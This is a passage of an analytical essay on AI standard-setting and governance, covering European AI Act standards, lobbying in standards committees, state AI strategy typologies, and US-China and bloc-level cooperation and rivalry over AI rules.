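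CEN and CENELEC can also adopt international standards, with or without changes, under agreements with ISO and IEC. About 20 of SC 42's projects overlap with the European programme. But the Commission rejected a prominent candidate, the ISO/IEC 42001 standard for managing AI within an organisation, because it found that the standard's idea of risk and overall aim differed fundamentally from those of the AI Act. Firms that shape an ISO standard may therefore still have to follow a different one in Europe.

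### Late standards and later deadlines

CEN and CENELEC were due to finish the standards by August 2025, but moved adoption to 2026, according to Adam Leon Smith's newsletter. In February 2025, a Commission review of all the drafts had found problems with their level of detail, their scope and how they fitted together. CADE's *Commission prepares fallback guidelines amid delays to technical standards* reports that several standards are now expected only by April 2027, and that the Commission is preparing interim guidance in case they are not ready.

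CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286, on quality management for the AI Act, on 12 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC adopted standard on quality management system for EU AI Act* (2026). The European Commission explains in its *General FAQ* that an adopted standard creates a presumption of compliance only after the Commission has reviewed it and published its reference.

Legislators have meanwhile given firms more time. The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026 for some uses and August 2027 for others. The National Law Review reported in July 2026, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, that an amendment that took effect that month had moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. If the remaining standards arrive in April 2027, firms facing the earlier deadline will have less than eight months to apply them, and the Commission's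 review will take up part of that time.

### Private drafters and public control

Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that monitors lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025 that a few large companies dominated the work on AI standards. It wanted the Commission to disclose who employs the experts and make consultants name their clients. The committee's online platform lists only the national body that appointed each expert, and the code of conduct restricts what participants may reveal about one another's affiliations.

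The Commission replied that, according to a questionnaire in the committee, civil society groups, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of the participants. The Commission has no official statistics of its own. Even an accurate headcount would not show who writes most of the text, and an independent expert may have industry clients. The Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration, according to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026). That finding concerns the Commission's conduct, not how much influence companies have over the drafts.

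Hennessy and Mügge argue that the Commission has more power over the process than this suggests. EU law gives CEN and CENELEC their official role, and legislators could take it away. The Commission also helps fund them and decides which standards to request. It complained that some multinationals held too many votes, especially in ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body. A 2022 law then allowed only representatives of national standards bodies to make decisions on the standards the Commission requests.

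The Commission has been unusually active in AI. Seven of its officials are registered as observers in JTC 21, where they explain the law and comment on drafts but cannot vote. The Commission says they do not take part in drafting, but two committee members told Hennessy and Mügge that officials had intervened when drafts departed from the AI Act. Hennessy and Mügge treat this cautiously because their ten interviews were off the record and others cannot check them.

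The Commission's control is strongest at the beginning, when it writes the request, and at the end, when it can refuse to recognise a standard. In between, the Commission depends largely on persuading the experts. Refusal causes problems if no other standard is ready. The Commission could write its own "common specifications" instead, but in February 2026 it had no plans to do so. Hennessy and Mügge warn that too much intervention could damage the legitimacy of European standard-setting. The Commission has much less influence at ISO and IEC, since it cannot supervise their daily work.

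This is more public involvement than Büthe and Mattli described for product standards. Companies that take part early may still shape the details, but within limits that a public authority has set.

### Three paths for private ethics standards

Companies and civil society groups also write ethics standards for AI without governments asking them to. In their article for the 2022 special issue, Auld and colleagues describe three paths these efforts could take. Büthe and colleagues summarise the paths in their introduction to the issue.

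On the path Auld and colleagues call "oppose and fend off", companies write their own rules to avoid government regulation and protect their reputations. Civil society groups may prefer private standards because they can press companies directly without waiting for slow official procedures. Auld and colleagues saw a shift towards "engage and push", in which private groups bring proposals into government rule-making. Companies may favour this because governments can make their competitors follow the same rules. The researchers found little sign in AI of the remaining path, "lead and inspire", but thought it might become possible given developments in other fields.

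JTC 21 resembles the "engage and push" path, although its members don't just lobby but also write details that may determine how most firms comply with the law. A company that once wanted to avoid regulation now has a strong reason to send its engineers to the committee.

### Paying for public participation

Consumers and workers have an interest in these details too, but few can pay someone to attend meetings for years. In 2011, Büthe and Mattli hoped that modest public funding could keep such groups involved. By 2022, Büthe and his co-authors doubted this. They thought keeping these groups involved was especially difficult when rules have to work across borders, and cited a German study in which most citizens felt they did not understand AI systems well enough.

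European experience gives some support to both views. The EU pays four organisations representing consumers, environmental groups, trade unions and small businesses a total of about €4.2 million a year for their work on all kinds of standards. The small-business organisation leads the JTC 21 working group responsible for risk management and quality management, and the consumer organisation has experts in every working group. The trade union confederation leads the task group on inclusiveness. The environmental organisation mostly just follows the work on AI.

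Money helps these organisations less at the international level. EU law entitles them to join committees at CEN and CENELEC, but at ISO and IEC each committee's national members decide whether to admit them. Some committees have turned down the environmental, trade union and small-business organisations, according to a Commission-backed forum that Hennessy and Mügge cite.

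## Cooperation and rivalry over AI standards between states

A company in one country can offer an algorithm to customers in dozens of others within hours. Büthe and colleagues expect AI to spread quickly across borders once its advantages are obvious, unless governments interfere. Public rules for AI, by contrast, remain mostly national. In *De-Globalisierung in der Standardisierung und Governance digitaler Technologien?* (2022), a chapter in a German volume on de-globalisation, Büthe asked whether the standardisation and governance of digital technologies were becoming less global. The 2022 essay cites this chapter when comparing AI code with other digital goods that cross borders easily.

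An AI system's code is easier to transfer between countries than its results, because a system trained on data from one culture may work quite differently in another. Governments that insist on national control over data can therefore fragment the digital world unintentionally, while those that censor information may do so on purpose.

### What governments plan to do

The OECD's count of 1,459 AI policy measures included both funding programmes and binding laws. Its database now covers more than 80 jurisdictions and organisations, according to *The OECD.AI Policy Navigator* (2025). But the large number of national measures doesn't show that they conflict.

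Djeffal, Siewert and Wurster (2022), in *Role of the state and responsibility in governing artificial intelligence*, found 1,829 policy measures in the AI strategies of 22 countries and the European Union, a separate count from the OECD's. China's strategy contained the most policy instruments (219) and Austria's the fewest (10). Across all the strategies, governments planned 816 direct public investments but only 158 laws and other binding rules.

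Djeffal and his co-authors then defined four types of state by how strongly each intervenes and whether it mainly promotes AI or controls its risks. An "entrepreneurial" state invests heavily to promote AI, while a "market-oriented" state promotes it by giving companies room. A "regulatory" state controls risks through law, and a "self-regulation-promoting" state encourages industry to control them. They scored each strategy from 0 to 1 on how closely it resembled each type, and counted scores above 0.5 as a match.

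| Strategy | Entrepreneurial | Market-oriented | Regulatory | Self-regulation-promoting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Germany | 0.75 | 0.34 | 0.63 | 0.43 |
| European Union | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| United States | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.38 | 0.57 |
| Russia | 0.10 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.68 |

Most strategies matched more than one type. Ten were both entrepreneurial and regulatory, and six were both market-oriented and self-regulation-promoting. Governments that invest heavily in AI often plan to regulate it too, contrary to the common idea that they must choose between investment and regulation. Büthe and colleagues group the states into two camps.

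These camps differ from the geopolitical ones. China and Germany belong to the first, and the United States and Russia to the second, so governments that see the state's role similarly are evidently not allies as a result. The scores are also a poor guide to later law, since the European Union barely counted as regulatory but adopted the AI Act in 2024. Another study, *The state's role in governing artificial intelligence*, examined 31 national strategies and instead grouped governments' roles into development, control and promotion.

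About 22 per cent of the measures in Djeffal and colleagues' study referred to responsible AI, and this share varied little with the type of state. They suggest that all states may promote responsibility but use different means. That would help explain why governments can endorse similar principles and still fail to agree on rules.

### Experts who cooperate and governments that do not

Von Ingersleben-Seip had worked with Büthe on standards before she wrote about AI on her own. According to CORDIS, their 2020 review for TRIGGER covered the effects of open standards and open-source software on innovation and competition. In the 2022 essay, they and three co-authors pointed to the puzzle that engineers from the United States and China write technical AI standards together, while their governments are much less willing to agree on the ethics of AI.

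Von Ingersleben-Seip (2023), in *Competition and cooperation in artificial intelligence standard setting*, explains the difference by the actors who belong to the standard-setting organisation, the issues it works on, and the "games" its members play. In game theory, a game is a situation where each side's best choice depends on what the others do. She considers common standards vital for a global framework, which she expects to lower the costs of doing business and make AI systems that threaten human rights less likely.

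SC 42, the joint AI subcommittee of ISO and IEC, is an example of cooperation. Its participants represent national standards bodies, which get most of their funding from private-sector members, according to *The strategic reach of technical standards* from Clingendael, a Dutch institute for international relations. The American National Standards Institute has chaired SC 42 since 2017. According to *Technical Standards*, a guide from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, the subcommittee developed or updated about 20 AI standards in 2022 and 2023. During those years, the US government was restricting exports of advanced chips to China.

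Von Ingersleben-Seip describes her empirical analysis as preliminary. It supports the view that actors, issues and games affect cooperation, but the three are hard to separate. She starts from a contrast between experts, who deal with technical questions, and governments, which deal with ethical ones. If the experts cooperate more, it could be because of who they are or what they discuss.

Cases in which engineers set ethical standards, or governments set technical ones, would help show whether the actors or the issue matters more. The IEEE, an engineering association, sets standards through an industry-led body. An early technical report from Oxford's former Future of Humanity Institute described the IEEE's AI standards as mainly about ethical concerns and ISO's as mainly about market efficiency. If engineers at the IEEE agreed on ethics as easily as their colleagues at ISO agree on vocabulary,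 the actors would seem to matter more than the issue. The International Telecommunication Union is the opposite case, a United Nations agency that has governments as members and sets technical standards. The comparison would still need care. The AI Standards Hub observes that diplomatic organisations and standards bodies that deal with AI ethics also differ in their goals, outputs and reach.

### A data format and a ban on facial recognition

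Two invented cases show how the games can differ. In the first, two countries want a common format for exchanging data between AI systems, and each already uses its own. In the second, they discuss a common rule on police use of facial recognition in public places. Country A wants to ban it, and country B wants every police force to be free to use it and share the results. The numbers are each country's gains compared with having no common rule, with country A's listed first.

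| | Country A's version | Country B's version | No common rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data format | 10, 4 | 4, 10 | 0, 0 |
| Facial recognition | 5, −5 | −5, 5 | 0, 0 |

Choosing the data format is a coordination game, like the hospital pump example, because even the country that has to switch gains 4. The format becomes more useful as more countries adopt it. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) similarly argues that interface standards need broad participation for AI systems to work together internationally.

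A country that accepts the other's rule on facial recognition loses 5, so it would rather have no rule. Negotiators could still get both countries to sign by writing that police should use the technology "responsibly", which would let each government carry on as before. A vague text may attract many supporters because it requires little of them.

Limits on military AI can pose another problem, which game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma. Two governments might both be safer if neither let software choose targets, but each might gain an advantage by secretly breaking an agreement not to do so. They therefore need some way to check on each other. A data format rarely requires such checks, because a company that departs from the format mostly harms itself.

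States may cooperate or compete over a standard, whether people call it technical or ethical. ISO/IEC 42001 came from an ordinary technical committee, yet the European Commission rejected its idea of risk. Bjørkholt's findings on tariffs suggest that political rivalry can slow technical work.

### Agreements since 2022

Büthe and colleagues found it hard to imagine meaningful international agreements on AI beyond fairly small groups of countries, because governments want such different things from the technology. They also thought it an open question at best whether private initiatives could fill the gap without government enforcement.

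Büthe and colleagues' main example was UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on the ethics of AI. UNESCO called it the first global agreement of its kind, but they objected that the United States was not a signatory. UNESCO's members adopt recommendations rather than sign them, and the United States was not a member at the time. It rejoined in July 2023, but in July 2025 the State Department announced that the country would leave again at the end of December 2026.

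The absence of the United States limited the reach of UNESCO's recommendation. But neither the country's earlier departure from UNESCO nor its latest withdrawal had much to do with AI, so the case is weak evidence that disagreement over AI ethics kept it out.

The AI summit in Paris in February 2025 is a better test, because AI was the only subject. Crum (2025) reports in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* that all EU member states and China supported the summit's statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, while the United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign. The group of supporters was not small, but the statement was a political declaration, not a treaty, so it doesn't contradict Büthe and colleagues' forecast, which concerned meaningful agreements.

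The two leading AI powers, the US and China, have since talked directly. After a summit in September 2026, the US government announced a dialogue on AI between the two countries and a channel for AI incidents, Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were necessary but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke (December 2026) in *The AI arms race has a new front*.

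US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further and said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (November 2026) that no written statement released after the talks contained that agreement. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi had already agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons, according to a Reuters report cited in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025).

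An unwritten agreement leaves each side free to decide what "involved" means. An officer who approves a list of targets in a few seconds is involved in some sense, and so is one who checks each target. If the situation resembles a prisoner's dilemma, neither side has much reason to trust the other's interpretation. The incident channel may be more useful, because officials can use it to ask what happened before they assume the worst.

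Büthe and colleagues also suggested that governments might need a grave crisis before they cooperated both broadly and deeply. They had in mind the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic, when cooperation between states partly broke down. The dialogue of 2026 began without a disaster on that scale, but it involves only two countries and has produced no published rules. Rivals can therefore start talking earlier than one might expect from the forecast, but it is still unknown whether they would accept binding limits without a crisis.

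### Two blocs, three or many

In the essay's most specific forecast, Büthe and colleagues feared that rivalry could split the digital world into an American and a Chinese bloc, and perhaps a European one. In a scenario they credit to Andrea Renda, Büthe's co-leader on TRIGGER, the blocs would share technical infrastructure but have very different applications and content. For example, chatbots in Beijing and Berlin might run on similar equipment but give different answers about politics.

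So far, governments have fought hardest over the equipment, the layer that Renda's scenario treats as shared. In October 2022, a month before the essay appeared, the US government imposed sweeping limits on exports of advanced chips to China. *Digital Disintegration* (Weymouth 2025) describes how the government extended these controls to more countries in the next two years and coordinated them with the Netherlands and Japan, whose companies make essential chipmaking equipment.

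Weymouth also finds more than three groups, which he calls "techno-blocs". These are coalitions in which governments and companies jointly control things that AI depends on, such as chips, data centres and energy. A country can belong to several. The United Arab Emirates agreed to follow US technology security standards in return for Nvidia chips, and an Emirati fund is helping to pay for data centres in France. Germany is developing an AI system for public services with OpenAI, but the German company SAP hosts it. China has built 97 cloud zones in 37 partner countries, according to a study Weymouth cites.

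The Paris statement also divided countries in an unexpected way, with China siding with the EU and the United Kingdom with the United States. The forecast of two or three blocs describes the rivalry between the largest powers fairly well, but it fits middle-sized countries less well because they can buy chips from one side, take money from another and follow the rules of a third.

### Companies as the cause of fragmentation

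Weymouth also disagrees with the essay about what causes the risk of fragmentation. Büthe and colleagues attribute it to intense rivalry between countries, while Weymouth argues that governments are mainly reacting to the power of a few companies. He reports that Nvidia supplies 92 per cent of the specialised processors in data centres and that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC does 65 per cent of the world's contract chipmaking. Such companies can decide who gets to build advanced AI and on what terms.

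CUDA, Nvidia's proprietary system for programming its chips, has become the de facto standard for AI development. In Büthe and Mattli's terms, it is a standard set by market competition, which one company won. No committee negotiated it, so national standards bodies had no chance to object, and a well-organised national system offers little help against it. Weymouth argues that trade rules don't help much either, because governments designed the World Trade Organization to restrain one another, not private companies. Governments therefore turn to export controls, bans on foreign platforms and selective alliances.

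The argument fits European policy well. The EU has few leading AI companies of its own, so it uses access to its market to make foreign ones follow its law. The argument fits the chip controls less well. Nvidia lost customers in China because of them, but their purpose was to limit China's access to advanced AI, which rivalry between states explains better than a wish to restrain Nvidia. Weymouth acknowledges that many techno-blocs form among countries that were already aligned.

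Part of his argument could fit Von Ingersleben-Seip's variables. If companies control the chips and the most advanced models, an organisation of governments may not include the actors needed to make an agreement work. Companies take part in technical committees but usually not in meetings between presidents.

### Learning from one another without a common rule

Crum questions whether the world needs a single set of rules. Supporters of the AI Act have hoped for a "Brussels effect", the legal scholar Anu Bradford's term for the worldwide spread of EU standards. The standards spread when companies follow the EU's strict rules everywhere to avoid the cost of making separate versions of a product, and when other governments copy those rules. Crum's main example is the EU's data protection law, which influenced legislation in California and Brazil.

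He gives several reasons to expect less of this in AI. Companies can often adapt an AI application to each market, especially when it is part of a car or a medical device. Users can replace one model with another more easily than they can leave a social network where all their friends are. Apart from its outright bans, the AI Act also consists largely of procedures companies must follow to assess and document risks. It leaves many of the details to later standards, so other legislators find few finished rules to copy.

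Crum's alternative is "experimentalist governance", a theory developed by Charles Sabel and Jonathan Zeitlin. It describes governments that face the same problem without knowing the best solution. Each tries its own rules, watches the results elsewhere and borrows what seems to work. For example, one country might require outside tests of medical AI while another relies on the manufacturer's own tests. If the outside tests caught many more dangerous errors, the second country could adopt them without signing an international agreement. The rules might become more alike over time, or stay different where circumstances differ.

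Crum's view is more hopeful than the essay's, but he assesses the AI Act in advance and gives no example of a government changing its AI rules after studying another's results. He also notes that the US government has pushed back against European digital rules, and that China seemed less interested in regulatory cooperation after the success of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI model. The talks of 2026 suggest that China still had some interest.

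Crum expects the AI market to have many competing applications, while Weymouth sees a handful of dominant companies. Both can be right, because Crum looks mostly at the products people use and Weymouth at the chips, computing power and advanced models behind them. A national regulator can experiment with rules for a diagnostic tool more easily than with rules for a foreign chipmaker its hospitals depend on.

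Learning from experience also works best when a country bears most of the consequences of its own rules. If weak testing rules lead to bad diagnoses, the patients are usually in the country that chose those rules, so its government has a reason to change them. But an AI system that attacks computers abroad harms people whose government had no say in how developers tested it. Countries can address such harms better through an agreement than by watching each other's experiments.
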